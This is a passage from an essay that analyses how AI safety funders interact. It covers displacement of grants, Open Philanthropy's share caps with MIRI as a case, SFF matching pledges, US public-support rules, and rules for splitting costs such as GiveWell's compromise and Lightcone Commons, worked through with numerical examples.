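Coefficient Giving did not publish a calculation. It was inviting donors who give at least $250,000 a year to use its advice, so it had an interest in the figure being high. But it was also telling them that its main funder's marginal grants are worth less than grants the donors could fund themselves, an unusual admission for a grantmaker.

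It gave four reasons why outside money can do so much, but not all of them support the multiple. One is that the whole field is short of money, with about a twentieth of the philanthropic funding that climate change gets. That shortage makes every grant more valuable, including Good Ventures' own, so it can't explain why an outsider's grant would be worth more. Another is that independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, which is true, but Coefficient Giving is unlikely to recommend a project it has overlooked.

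The other two reasons can explain the multiple. Good Ventures turns down some work that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and some organisations are more effective with more than one funder. A right-of-centre policy group, for example, benefits from donors its audience recognises as right of centre.

In the model where all funders share a bar *B*, an outsider's gift is worth at most *B* per dollar. The recommended opportunities can be worth more than Good Ventures' marginal grant because Good Ventures won't fund them, or because the donor's identity matters. If that marginal grant is worth 6 per dollar, the recommended opportunities are worth between 12 and 30, or two to five times as much.

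That advantage can survive some displacement. Suppose a donor funds a project worth 30, and there is a 50% chance that another of Coefficient Giving's clients would have paid for it. In that case, the client would instead fund a different recommended project, worth 12. The donor's dollar is worth 21 on average, still 3.5 times the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant.

The SFF evaluator who listed the avoided areas in 2024 similarly estimated that organisations in those areas faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. This is also an informed guess, but the evaluator had just compared many such applications.

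Both figures may now be out of date. Coefficient Giving published its own on October 2, 2025, one day after announcing that Good Ventures would consider digital minds and more right-of-centre work. As Good Ventures funds more of these projects, fewer of the best ones remain for outsiders. But Coefficient Giving also expected its AI safety commitments to almost triple in 2026. If it has to accept weaker projects to spend that much, its marginal grant will be worth less and the multiple could rise.

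### The Long-Term Future Fund's niche

For nine years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the best-known place to apply for money that larger funders wouldn't provide. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The average grant was about $42,000, while grants from many institutional funders started in the hundreds of thousands.

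The LTFF's managers made their case for the fund in late 2024. They supported independent researchers who had no employer to apply through, and people moving into the field from other careers. They said they could take odd projects seriously and tolerate more bad publicity than most funders. They also wanted to pay for safety research outside the AI companies, so that more people could criticise those companies freely. The fund could step in when another funder left an area for reasons unrelated to the area's value, as Good Ventures had just done.

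They thought this would take well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays only about ten people for a year. The fund gave $1.2 million in 2025, so it could have replaced only a small part of what Good Ventures had stopped funding.

The case is stronger for some of these grants than for others. A large foundation that rarely considers a $30,000 application from an individual won't cut its giving when the LTFF approves one. But Open Philanthropy had its own programme for people changing careers, and one reader suggested that the LTFF should mostly leave such grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on work it was unwilling to fund. The LTFF's managers had already noticed that new training programmes were taking over part of this role, and they expected to make fewer grants to people just starting out.

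By August 2026 the overlap had grown. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's outgoing head explained the closure by noting that other funders now ran large programmes of technical, policy and career grants. The managers also thought their other work was more useful.

The LTFF set out to fund what others refused, but it left gaps too. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many of the grants its head was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the centre. These included grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy. Over time, its head came to consider fewer of them.

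The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. It argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that new organisations need such money now to prepare for the much larger sums coming. That is plausible, but neither fund has published data on how often rejected applicants went ahead anyway. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* notes that the group relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, but has not yet evaluated the new fund.

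### When the others were right to refuse

A project may lack other funders because it is bad. How much this should worry a donor depends on why the others said no.

Suppose 100 projects apply to funder B, half of them worth 10 per dollar and half worth nothing. B funds 80% of the good ones and mistakenly funds 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 10 good projects and 40 bad ones. If funder A then reviews these with the same skill, and its mistakes are independent of B's, it accepts 8 good projects and 8 bad ones, so its grants are worth 5 per dollar on average.

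Now suppose B turned away all 100 because they were in an area it doesn't support. A accepts 40 good projects and 10 bad ones, and its grants are worth 8 per dollar. If A's next-best grant is worth 6, A should fund projects that B excluded by policy but not those B examined and rejected, even though displacement is close to zero in both cases.

Good Ventures' exits in 2024 were closer to exclusion by policy. Good Ventures said in its announcement that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and the recommendations had come from Open Philanthropy's own staff. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said that every area he funded used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if supporting it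 seemed to do more good than harm on average.

But judgements about quality also played some part. Moskovitz said he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust the recommendations by default, and had focused the cuts on areas where he had little conviction. Habryka called the policy a blacklist because it ruled out organisations by their associations and methods, whether or not their work reduced the risk from AI. Moskovitz accepted that he had cut broadly, since he could not get to know every grantee. A broad cut removes funding from good and bad projects alike, so a donor who can tell them apart has more to gain from filling the gap.

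Other refusals are better evidence about the quality of the work. The SFF evaluator's list also included work that Open Philanthropy had considered and judged below its bar, such as most research on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason). A donor who funds that work needs a reason to think Open Philanthropy misjudged it.

A funder's mistakes also do more harm when displacement is low. If A gives to a harmful project that B would have funded in full anyway, the harm happens either way, and A has only freed B's money. If nobody else would have funded it, A is responsible for all of the harm. One participant in the 2024 discussion worried that the donors who replaced Good Ventures would be less careful about projects that could damage the whole field's reputation, and gave the FTX money of 2022 as an example. Moskovitz replied that spreading such projects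 across several funders sometimes reduces some of the risks.

Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, warns new donors about grantmaking organisations that worry so much about funding other people's rejects that they become conservative and all make the same mistakes, missing small and unusual projects.

A donor can often find out why a funder declined a project by asking. Coefficient Giving's staff know which projects they liked but could not get Good Ventures to fund, and they regularly refer them to other donors. The staff have also said that most guesses they hear about why they declined something are wrong.

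## Caps on a funder's share of a grantee's budget, and matching offers

A funder with a share cap won't provide more than a fixed fraction of a grantee's budget. It may therefore give more when others give more, which is the opposite of topping up, until the grantee has all the money the funder thinks it needs.

In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Muehlhauser (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, because an organisation too dependent on Open Philanthropy would have "fragile" finances. One way to stay under 50% was to match the combined gifts of an organisation's other donors, up to the size of its funding gap. Muehlhauser worried that some donors might "wait us out", holding back gifts to make the gap look larger, while others might "front-run us", giving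 early so that Open Philanthropy had more to match.

### How a cap changes the value of a gift

Suppose funder B will provide at most a fraction *s* of a lab's budget, and other donors give *O*. If B gives *G*, the budget is *O* + *G*, so *G* can be at most *s*(*O* + *G*). Solving for *G* gives B's limit:

*G* ≤ *sO* / (1 − *s*)

With a 50% cap, B can give as much as everyone else combined, so each outside dollar lets B give another dollar. Each outside dollar lets B give another $4 with an 80% cap, or 25 cents with a 20% cap. If B always gives as much as its cap allows, the displacement rate *d* for these three caps is −1, −4 and −0.25, respectively.

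B probably also has a target, *T*, for the lab's total budget. It then gives the smaller of its limit and the remaining gap, *T* − *O*. The two amounts are equal when *O* = (1 − *s*)*T*. Until outside gifts reach that level, each outside dollar increases B's grant. Above it, B only fills the gap, so each outside dollar displaces one of B's. The table shows this for a target of $1 million and a 50% cap.

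| Others give | B gives | Lab's total | What another outside dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $2 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | Nothing |
| $700,000 | $300,000 | $1 million | Nothing |

So the same gift can add twice its amount to the lab's budget or add nothing, depending on how much the lab has already raised from others. If a dollar is worth 10 at the lab and 6 in B's next-best use, an outside dollar is worth 14 below the $500,000 threshold and 6 above it. With an 80% cap, an outside dollar is worth 26 until others have given $200,000, and 6 after that.

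A large gift can both bring in and displace another funder's money. If others have given $400,000 and funder A adds $200,000, the first half of A's gift brings in $100,000 from B and the second half displaces $100,000. B gives $400,000 with or without A's gift, so *d* is zero overall.

The threshold also explains why Muehlhauser expected some donors to hurry and others to wait. Suppose others have given $300,000 and A has $100,000 to give. If A gives before B decides, B matches $400,000 and the lab gets $800,000. If A waits until B has paid, B matches only $300,000 and the lab gets $700,000. But if others have already given $500,000 and A has $200,000, the lab gets $1 million if A gives first and $1.2 million if A waits until B has paid its $500,000. A might think the lab can use the extra $200,000 well even if B disagrees.

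Few donors know B's cap, B's target and the lab's other income well enough to tell which case they are in. The lab often does know, and it gains by telling B about every other donor when it is below the threshold and by keeping quiet about them when it is above.

Caps can also keep two willing funders from giving. If B and C each have a 50% cap and nobody else supports the lab, they could fund it together, but whichever paid first would be providing 100% of the lab's funding until the other paid. Each therefore needs a promise from the other before it can commit.

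### The cap in practice at MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group in Berkeley. It kept the grant small because it doubted MIRI's research approach and didn't want to signal too strong an endorsement, so a funder's small share of a grantee's budget isn't always the result of a cap.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) says it was "now aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget". The $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the increase in Open Philanthropy's support was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI's existing donors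 had therefore helped to bring in the grant, though probably no single small donor made the difference.

Because Open Philanthropy fixed the amount in advance, another $50,000 from an individual in 2018 would not have changed that year's payment, and *d* would have been zero. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more if MIRI could spend more and raised enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share of the budget at or below half. If Open Philanthropy also thought the extra spending valuable enough, outside gifts could have led it to give more, making *d* negative. In its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) forecast larger budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million would be 45% of the first and 36% of the second.

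By 2020 the share looked higher. MIRI (2020) announced a new two-year grant of $7.7 million, which with the rest of a 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. But about $1.46 million of the new grant was meant to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had begun giving through Open Philanthropy. Without his part, the share was about 50%.

This broke the cap only if the limit applied to everything Open Philanthropy recommended, rather than just to money from its main funders. The total it recommended matters more for MIRI's resilience, since MIRI could have lost 60% of its budget if that one organisation had changed its mind. The partnership with Delo soon ended, and other funders covered the money. The 50% may also be a coincidence, since Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) attributes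 the final figure to the combined judgements of a committee and does not mention a cap.

### How much grantees depend on one funder now

Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a current general cap on the share of a grantee's budget it will provide. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* covers overheads, payments and reporting, but not that share.

In 2024 an SFF evaluator wrote that even organisations Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80% of their money from it. This was one well-informed person's impression. Good Ventures could have reached that share with or without an 80% cap. If others have given a lab $200,000, a funder with no cap that wants the lab to have $1 million will give $800,000, and the next outside dollar will displace one of the funder's. A funder with an 80% cap that wants the lab to have $2 million will also give $800,000, but the next outside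 dollar will bring in four more from the funder. A donor can't distinguish these cases by the funder's current share, so they have to ask the funder what it would do if the lab raised more money.

Large grants can increase this dependence by making other fundraising less urgent. When Open Philanthropy considered giving the Centre for Effective Altruism $5 million over two years, it expected about $3.1 million to increase the centre's budgets for 2017 and 2018. It thought the remaining $1.9 million or so would partly make up for reduced fundraising from other donors and partly go into reserves. That puts *d* between zero and 0.375. The displacement worried Open Philanthropy less than usual because most of the centre's other donors had similar values.

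GiveWell (2017), on a page last updated in December 2025, still describes a much stricter cap, which limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures for GiveWell's own operations to 20% of its operating expenses. In 2013, GiveWell had explained why it wanted a limit as a grantee. It said it would struggle to stay independent if it relied on Good Ventures so much that losing the money would force it to shrink. Raising money from individuals also kept it accountable to the donors it was meant to serve.

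### The US public support test

American charities also have a legal reason to avoid relying on one donor. US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules, unless it qualifies as a public charity. Many research and advocacy groups qualify through the public support test. The most common form of the test requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Money from governments and from other publicly supported charities generally counts in full.

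Suppose a lab receives $5 million over five years, $4 million from one private foundation and the rest from many small donors. Only $100,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support, so the lab's public support is $1.1 million, or 22% of the total, which is less than the third that the main test requires. The lab might still qualify, because a charity with at least 10% can use other evidence to show that it serves the public and seeks its support. If the rest of the money comes from small donors, the lab passes the main test as long as the foundation provides no more than about 69% of the total.

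A 50% cap would therefore help this lab pass the test, but wouldn't guarantee it. If one foundation gave half and five wealthy individuals gave 10% each, each of the six would count for only 2%, for a total of 12%. The test is easier to pass with many small donors, which makes it harder for labs in a field with a few large ones.

A lab can also pass the legal test while depending almost entirely on one funder's decisions. Coefficient Giving often recommends grants through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a public charity. It tells grantees that money from its funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust counts as public support, while money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not. If the $4 million came through one of those funds, all of the lab's $5 million could count, but the lab would still lose the $4 million if Coefficient Giving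 stopped funding it.

New charities have five years before they have to pass the test, and projects hosted by a university or another charity don't take it themselves. For many AI safety groups, the test is only a weak reason to refuse a large grant, but it is a reason to ask which legal entity is paying.

### Matching pledges as caps with published terms

A matching offer works like a share cap with terms the donor can see. If a funder adds *r* dollars for every outside dollar, it provides *r*/(1 + *r*) of the combined total. A 1-to-1 match corresponds to a 50% cap, a 4-to-1 match to an 80% cap, and a match of 25 cents per dollar to GiveWell's 20%.

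SFF introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round. They made up $9.71 million (28%) of the $34.33 million it recommended from Jaan Tallinn, including some money that it had already awarded as speculation grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists pledges to 29 projects, worth $8.83 million. Applicants chose their own matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar, and 22 of the 29 chose 1-to-1. To claim the full amount, the projects would have to raise about $15.4 million. Four groups that chose the lowest rate would have to raise more than half of that: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project.

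A pledge differs from a cap with a target because donations beyond the match don't reduce what the funder pays. If SFF offers a lab up to $100,000 at 1-to-1 and the lab raises $150,000, SFF still pays $100,000. The last $50,000 adds to the lab's budget in full, so *d* rises from −1 to zero, rather than to 1 as it would under a cap with a target. Donors have less reason to hold back, at least until SFF next decides how much the lab needs.

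When matching money has a minimum payment, a gift that brings a grantee up to the minimum can have an unusually large effect. SFF pays out matching money in amounts of at least $10,000 a quarter. Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying competition in AI, told donors that it had a 1-to-1 match of up to $26,000, but had to raise at least $10,000 to unlock any of it. If it had already raised $9,000, a donor who gave another $1,000 would have unlocked $10,000 in matching money.

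Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a reason to ask for a matching pledge instead of an ordinary grant, because the fund's software scales up evaluators' valuations of pledges. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the software estimates a grant's value with and without the outside donations needed to claim the match, then multiplies the valuations by the ratio of the two estimates, called the "leverage multiplier".

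Suppose evaluators value every dollar to a lab equally and expect the lab to claim all of a $100,000 matching pledge. With a 1-to-1 match, the software counts $200,000 instead of $100,000, so the multiplier is 2. With a match of 25 cents per dollar, the lab has to raise $400,000 to claim the pledge, so the total is $500,000 and the multiplier is 5. In practice the multipliers would be lower, because extra dollars usually do less good.

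The published outline of the calculation accounts for pledges that labs fail to claim, but has no separate discount for donations they would have received anyway. If only a tenth of that $400,000 is new money, the pledge brings the lab $140,000 in total, and the multiplier should be 1.4. A lab with large commitments from other funders could therefore gain the most weight from a match even if the match brings in the least new money.

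### When the money would have come anyway

A match is real if the matching money would not otherwise reach the lab. Even then, it adds less value than "double your donation" suggests, because the matching funder would have used its money for something else. If a dollar is worth *v* at the lab and *w* in that other use, a real match at rate *r* adds *r*(*v* − *w*) to the value of each donated dollar. With *v* = 10 and *w* = 6, a 1-to-1 match raises that value from 10 to 14.

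A match adds nothing if other donors would have filled it. *EA Funds organisational update* reported that Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the Long-Term Future Fund was full in December 2023. Before then, a donor would have had to guess whether others would fill it. If there is a 50% chance that others will claim all of a 1-to-1 match, the dollar in the last example is worth 12 on average.

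MIRI's 1-to-1 match from SFF, worth about $1.6 million, was more likely than most to be real. Someone who worked part-time for SFF said that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. The same person guessed that if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant, SFF would have given it less, "but not a lot less". MIRI had apparently given up a fairly large certain grant for the chance of a somewhat larger one. Its donors' gifts mattered more because MIRI had risked losing SFF's money.

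That works only if the funder withholds the unmatched money for good. If MIRI had raised $1 million and SFF had made up the missing $600,000 a few months later, the match would have done little except delay that money. The SFF worker didn't expect SFF to make up the shortfall, because weak support from other donors would make it less enthusiastic about MIRI in future.

Whether the pledge attracts new donations matters more to Tallinn, but SFF's rules don't require it to. A gift qualifies if the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor had already promised it or has never heard of the match. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million by September 30, 2026 to claim its $719,000. It had reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025, so payments it was already expecting might have been enough.

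SFF excludes from matching any money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders. In 2025 that meant only Tallinn, so Coefficient Giving grants could be matched. SFF continued the programme in 2026, and its announcement again named Tallinn as the funder. If the exclusion also covered Moskovitz, grants from Good Ventures would not qualify, and a lab that got 80% of its budget from Coefficient Giving would find it much harder to raise money that did. The match would then be a better test of whether the lab could attract other funders.

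Lightcone Commons no longer gives matching requests special treatment. Its evaluators treat them as ordinary evidence about a grant's cost-effectiveness. One former SFF applicant welcomed the change, arguing that "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual".

The platform nevertheless began with a conditional offer from Tallinn to give $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. The other contributions on its tentative list totaled about $14.3 million. If everyone else on the list paid, the condition would be met even without the roughly $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Moskovitz's $5 million was the only contribution whose loss alone would leave the total short, at about $9.3 million. *Lightcone Commons* does not specify what Tallinn would have given if the total had fallen just short.

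Manifund's estimate of $45 million for the first round suggests that the others comfortably passed $10 million. Even if they hadn't, Tallinn could have spent the money through SFF, which supports many similar projects. A donor who values SFF's grants as highly as Lightcone's should therefore give little weight to the match. The condition may have been more useful for keeping Tallinn from being almost the only funder of a new platform.

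### Independence against projects left short

One argument for caps is the risk to a grantee when its main funder leaves. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the best test of whether funding is too concentrated is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder, and often nobody could. Lewars also describes strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars advises major donors and runs a small fund, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But Good Ventures' exits in 2024 showed that the risk of losing a main funder is real.

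Relying on one kind of income is normal for charities. Bridgespan's *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* reports that 74% of a sample of 175 had one main category of revenue, and questions the common advice to diversify across categories. But a category can contain many donors. A lab with grants from five foundations has one main category of revenue, as does a lab with a single foundation, but only the first can survive losing any one of its funders.

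A cap does not create those other donors. Suppose the lab with a $1 million target raises only $200,000 from others. Without a cap, B gives $800,000. With a 50% cap, B gives $200,000, and the lab has a budget of $400,000. If B then leaves, the lab has $200,000 in either case. The cap reduces the drop from $800,000 to $200,000, but mainly because it kept the lab's budget small while B was funding it.

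This loses a lot of value if the lab is good. With *v* = 10 and *w* = 6, moving $600,000 from the lab to B's next-best use reduces total value by 2.4 million units, about a quarter of what the fully funded lab would produce. The loss disappears only if the cap prompts others to give another $300,000, which B then matches. Even then, if those donors would otherwise have put their money to uses as good as B's next-best one, the total value is no higher than if B had paid the full $800,000, so any gain has to come from the lab's greater independence and stability.

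Caps are easier to justify for a well-known organisation that could find other donors if it tried. GiveWell, with thousands of individual supporters, can manage under a 20% cap. A new research group in an obscure field may have only one funder who understands its work, so a cap could leave it short of money.

Lewars accepts that when there are more funders, two of them may accidentally pay for the same thing, and a harmful project is more likely to find one enthusiastic backer. A matching requirement gives some protection against the second risk, because at least one more donor must agree to give. But it protects much less when that donor gives because of the match.

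A funder can also pay for a reserve, which makes a grantee less fragile without limiting the funder's share of its budget. In 2017 MIRI planned its growth around keeping 18 months of spending in reserve. If the $1 million lab had an 18-month reserve and lost a funder that provided 80% of its budget, it could continue at full size for almost two years while it looked for others. The $1.5 million reserve would only earn interest until it was needed, but the lab could do all of its research while it waited for new funders.

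## Rules for dividing the cost between funders

Funders who want to support the same project can agree in advance how to share its cost, so that neither has to wait for the other to give in. The rules differ in who pays and how much the grantee ends up with. Under each rule, some funder can pay less by misstating what it wants.

### Splitting the difference

Alice and Bob, the two donors in the giver's dilemma, can each pay half of a charity's funding gap because they agree on how large the gap is. GiveWell had a harder case in 2014, when it wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative to raise up to $6.3 million and another donor wanted it to raise up to $8.3 million. The donor accepted GiveWell's analysis of how much the charity could use but had slightly different values.

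Their compromise of $6.8 million offset half of the donor's $1 million gift. Taking the midpoint of the two targets would have produced $7.3 million, as much as the donor could have gained through secrecy.

About two weeks later, GiveWell offered similar terms to other donors. It was holding donations to pass on to charities, and it didn't want any charity's total funding to exceed the maximum it thought the charity could use. Suppose Barbara gives $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) in early December, and AMF then reaches its maximum. GiveWell sends the money it holds to other charities instead, so Barbara's gift has in effect gone to them. Under the new terms, if Barbara told GiveWell she thought the maximum was too low, GiveWell would verify her gift and raise the maximum by $5,000, which cuts *d* from 1 to 0.5.

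If Barbara says nothing and waits until GiveWell has passed on its money, her whole $10,000 adds to AMF's budget that year. GiveWell accepted that some donors would wait or hide their gifts, but expected the problem to be small, because it would eventually learn about the gifts and allow for them in later targets. A donor who agrees with the maximum also has a reason to pretend to object to it, since GiveWell offsets the gifts of donors who don't object. But nobody gains by exaggerating how much the charity needs, because the adjustment depends only on the size of the gift.

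David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's first post, suggested giving more weight to whoever was moving more money. By Barry's count, GiveWell would direct $3.3 million to the charity and the donor would give $1 million. Weighting their two targets by these amounts gives $6.77 million, close to GiveWell's compromise. But this version rewards exaggeration, because a donor who gave $1 million and said the charity needed $25 million would raise the target by $4.35 million.

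Barry preferred a version that replaces the donor's stated target with $7.3 million, the most the donor could have achieved by waiting. The compromise is then $6.53 million however much more the donor claims to want, so the donor has no reason to exaggerate. But the gift adds only about $230,000 to the charity's budget, compared with $500,000 under GiveWell's compromise and $1 million if the donor keeps quiet. The donor therefore has a stronger reason to keep quiet than under GiveWell's compromise.

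### Good Ventures' "fair share"

For its 2015 recommendations, GiveWell chose a rule it called "splitting", which needed no negotiation with individual donors. GiveWell judged what fraction of each charity's funding gap was Good Ventures' "fair share", recommended that Good Ventures give that much, and left the rest to other donors.

As with the grants that Good Ventures announced early in 2014, individuals' gifts add to a charity's budget in full, but the charity ends up short of money if individuals give too little.

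The economist Nageeb Ali had never come across splitting but thought it defensible. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali liked that GiveWell moved first. Donors who choose at the same time, without talking, can only guess each other's plans. If GiveWell announces Good Ventures' share, individuals can see how much remains for them to raise. A matching offer gives them no such goal, and would tie Good Ventures' money to whichever charities individuals prefer.

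Ali also described the "1/*n* rule", under which each of *n* people who can't coordinate takes on 1/*n* of the job. If ten donors each pay $100,000 towards a $1 million gap, the charity gets what it needs and no donor has to know what the others did. The rule makes little sense when some donors have far more money than others. If the donors were Good Ventures and 999 individuals, Good Ventures would pay only a thousandth of the cost.

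Dividing the cost by size is the obvious fix, but it requires the funders to agree on how to measure size. The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argued that Good Ventures was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors that its fair share was probably over 80%. Good Ventures' 2014 gifts to the recommended charities suggest a share just above half, since they were slightly larger than what GiveWell expected from all individuals combined. Hoffman instead compared the donors' overall scale. Good Ventures planned to give away around $10 billion, and Open Philanthropy's yearly budget was 5% of the available capital. If that came to $500 million a year, Good Ventures' share would exceed 80% as long as the other donors had less than $125 million a year between them.

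Hoffman also questioned the reasons for splitting at all. One was that if Good Ventures promised to fill every gap, other donors would move their money to their second choices. Hoffman thought this treated those donors as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative. Another was that a charity with a single funder might lose its independence. A third was that GiveWell would lose a source of information, since it would be a bad sign if outside donors stopped supporting a charity. Hoffman replied that few of those donors might be evaluating the charities seriously, in which case GiveWell would learn little from their gifts.

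Hoffman advised Good Ventures to fund the charities fully if they were among its best options, and otherwise to stop funding them. Hoffman argued that visible funding gaps could mislead donors into thinking Good Ventures lacked the money to fill them. But a partial grant can be right even when there are no other donors. If the first half of a charity's gap produces 10 units of value per dollar, the second half produces 5, and Good Ventures' next-best use of the money produces 6, Good Ventures should fund only the first half.

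A funder that sets its own fair share can pay less by choosing a measure of size that suits it. Individuals can also gain by underreporting their giving, so that GiveWell expects less from them the following year.

Under Ali's mixed scheme, Good Ventures pays half of the gap, waits, and then fills part of the rest. This would make a large shortfall less likely. GiveWell could publish the formula for the second payment in advance and base the payment on its latest information about each charity. But donors would again have a reason to wait until after the second payment, because only gifts made before it reduce it. If the second payment covers half of the remaining gap and every individual donor waits, Good Ventures pays $750,000 of a $1 million gap.

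### Each funder pays half of what it wants

Oliver Habryka has described a rule for two funders that give away about the same amount each year but disagree about how much a grantee should get. Each funder pays half of the total it thinks the grantee should get. Habryka followed this rule when evaluating grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and for Lightspeed Grants, an earlier grant programme.

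Suppose funder A thinks a lab should have $100,000 and funder B thinks it should have $150,000. A pays $50,000 and B pays $75,000, so the lab gets $125,000, halfway between their two targets.

Habryka also described a version for a funder that has already paid, although he thought funders should usually not take back money they had promised. Suppose A has given the lab the full $100,000, and B then adds $50,000, bringing the total to $150,000. A may take back $25,000, which leaves the lab with $125,000. B's $50,000 has added $25,000 to the lab's budget, so *d* is 0.5, as it was in GiveWell's compromise. Under a top-up policy, A would have taken back all $50,000.

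A lab can end up with less money from two funders than from one. If only B were interested, B would pay the full $150,000. When A is also interested, A's $50,000 displaces $75,000 of B's money, so *d* is 1.5 and the lab gets only $125,000. The lab therefore has a good reason not to tell B about A.

The rule also depends on both funders honestly stating the total they want the lab to receive. B can claim to want $200,000, pay half of that, and bring the lab up to the $150,000 that B really wants. A then thinks the lab has too much and can claim to want less. If both keep adjusting their claims, A ends up paying nothing and B pays the whole $150,000, just as when two funders with different targets both top up. Habryka was describing his own behaviour towards other funders. The rule is more likely to work between grantmakers who deal with each other often, because they would notice a pattern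 of odd claims.

Someone who defended Open Philanthropy in the dispute over SFF's $200,000 proposed a simpler arrangement, in which one funder promises the full cost at once and lowers its grant to half if another funder later joins. The lab doesn't have to wait, and it avoids the risk of getting nothing because each funder relied on the other. But if a second funder contributes $50,000 to a $100,000 project, the first gives $50,000 less, so the lab's budget stays the same. The second funder has a reason to join only if it cares about fairness or likes what the first funder will do with the money it gets back.

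### Splitting in proportion to budgets

Habryka's rule for equal funders would burden a smaller funder more. If A gives away $10 million a year and B gives away $5 million, paying half the cost of a shared project takes twice as large a fraction of B's budget as of A's. Habryka's newer platform, Lightcone Commons, instead splits the cost in proportion to how much each funder is giving away in the round.

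It also removes the need for funders to compromise on how much the project should get in total. According to *Lightcone Commons*, if one funder wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The table applies both rules to this case, with A favouring $100,000 and B favouring $150,000.

| Rule | Budgets | A pays | B pays | Lab gets |
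|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's | Equal | $50,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | Equal | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | A $10M, B $5M | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | A $5M, B $10M | $33,333 | $116,667 | $150,000 |

Habryka's rule doesn't cover unequal budgets, but one could extend it by weighting each funder's preferred total by its share of their combined budget. If A had $10 million, twice B's budget, A would pay two thirds of $100,000 and B would pay one third of $150,000. The lab would get $116,667, which is closer to A's preferred total because A has the larger budget. By contrast, under the Lightcone rule, budgets determine who pays but not how much the lab gets.

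This is better for the lab, which no longer loses money when a second funder is interested. But A's money still displaces B's. When A has $10 million and B has $5 million, B would have paid the full $150,000 without A, so A's $66,667 adds nothing to the lab's budget and A's *d* is 1. B's $83,333 adds $50,000, because A alone would have given $100,000, so B's *d* is 0.4.

A can at least find out what B would fund with the money A frees. Every funder on the platform submits a funding order, in which it ranks the items it would fund and sets how far it would fund each before moving to the next. If A pays $66,667 towards the lab, the software allocates B's freed money to the next items in B's order, and A can see the result before committing. A also benefits when B shares the cost of projects that A would otherwise have funded alone.

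Funders can put evaluators in their funding orders and leave the ranking of projects to them. The software then applies the proportional rule twice, first to divide each evaluator's budget between funders and then to divide each project's cost between evaluators. Suppose A has $10 million, B has $5 million, and both want an evaluator called Carol to have a total of $3 million. A provides $2 million and B provides $1 million. If Carol and another evaluator, who has $1.5 million, both want to fund a $90,000 project, Carol provides $60,000 and the other evaluator provides $30,000. Of Carol's $60,000, $40,000 comes from A and $20,000 from B.

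Lightcone Commons took most of this from SFF's S-process, which tends to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If only one evaluator likes a project, nobody else has to agree to fund it, but all the money comes from that evaluator's budget. Habryka told Chen that the process also includes a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's valuations, which gives funders who prefer a consensus another option.

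Lightcone Commons measures a funder's size only by the money it brings to the round. The first round tentatively lists $10 million from Tallinn and $5 million from Moskovitz, so Tallinn would pay twice as much towards a project they both wanted, although Moskovitz gives away far more in total. Someone who agreed with Hoffman about Good Ventures' fair share would want Moskovitz to pay most of the cost.

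A funder can lower its share of the cost by putting less money into the round. If A puts in $5 million and spends its other $5 million elsewhere, its share of the first $100,000 falls from $66,667 to $50,000, but it gives up the chance to split the cost of whatever it funds elsewhere. Lightcone Commons claims only that its rule is "good enough" and very flexible.

### Ranking a project low so that others pay

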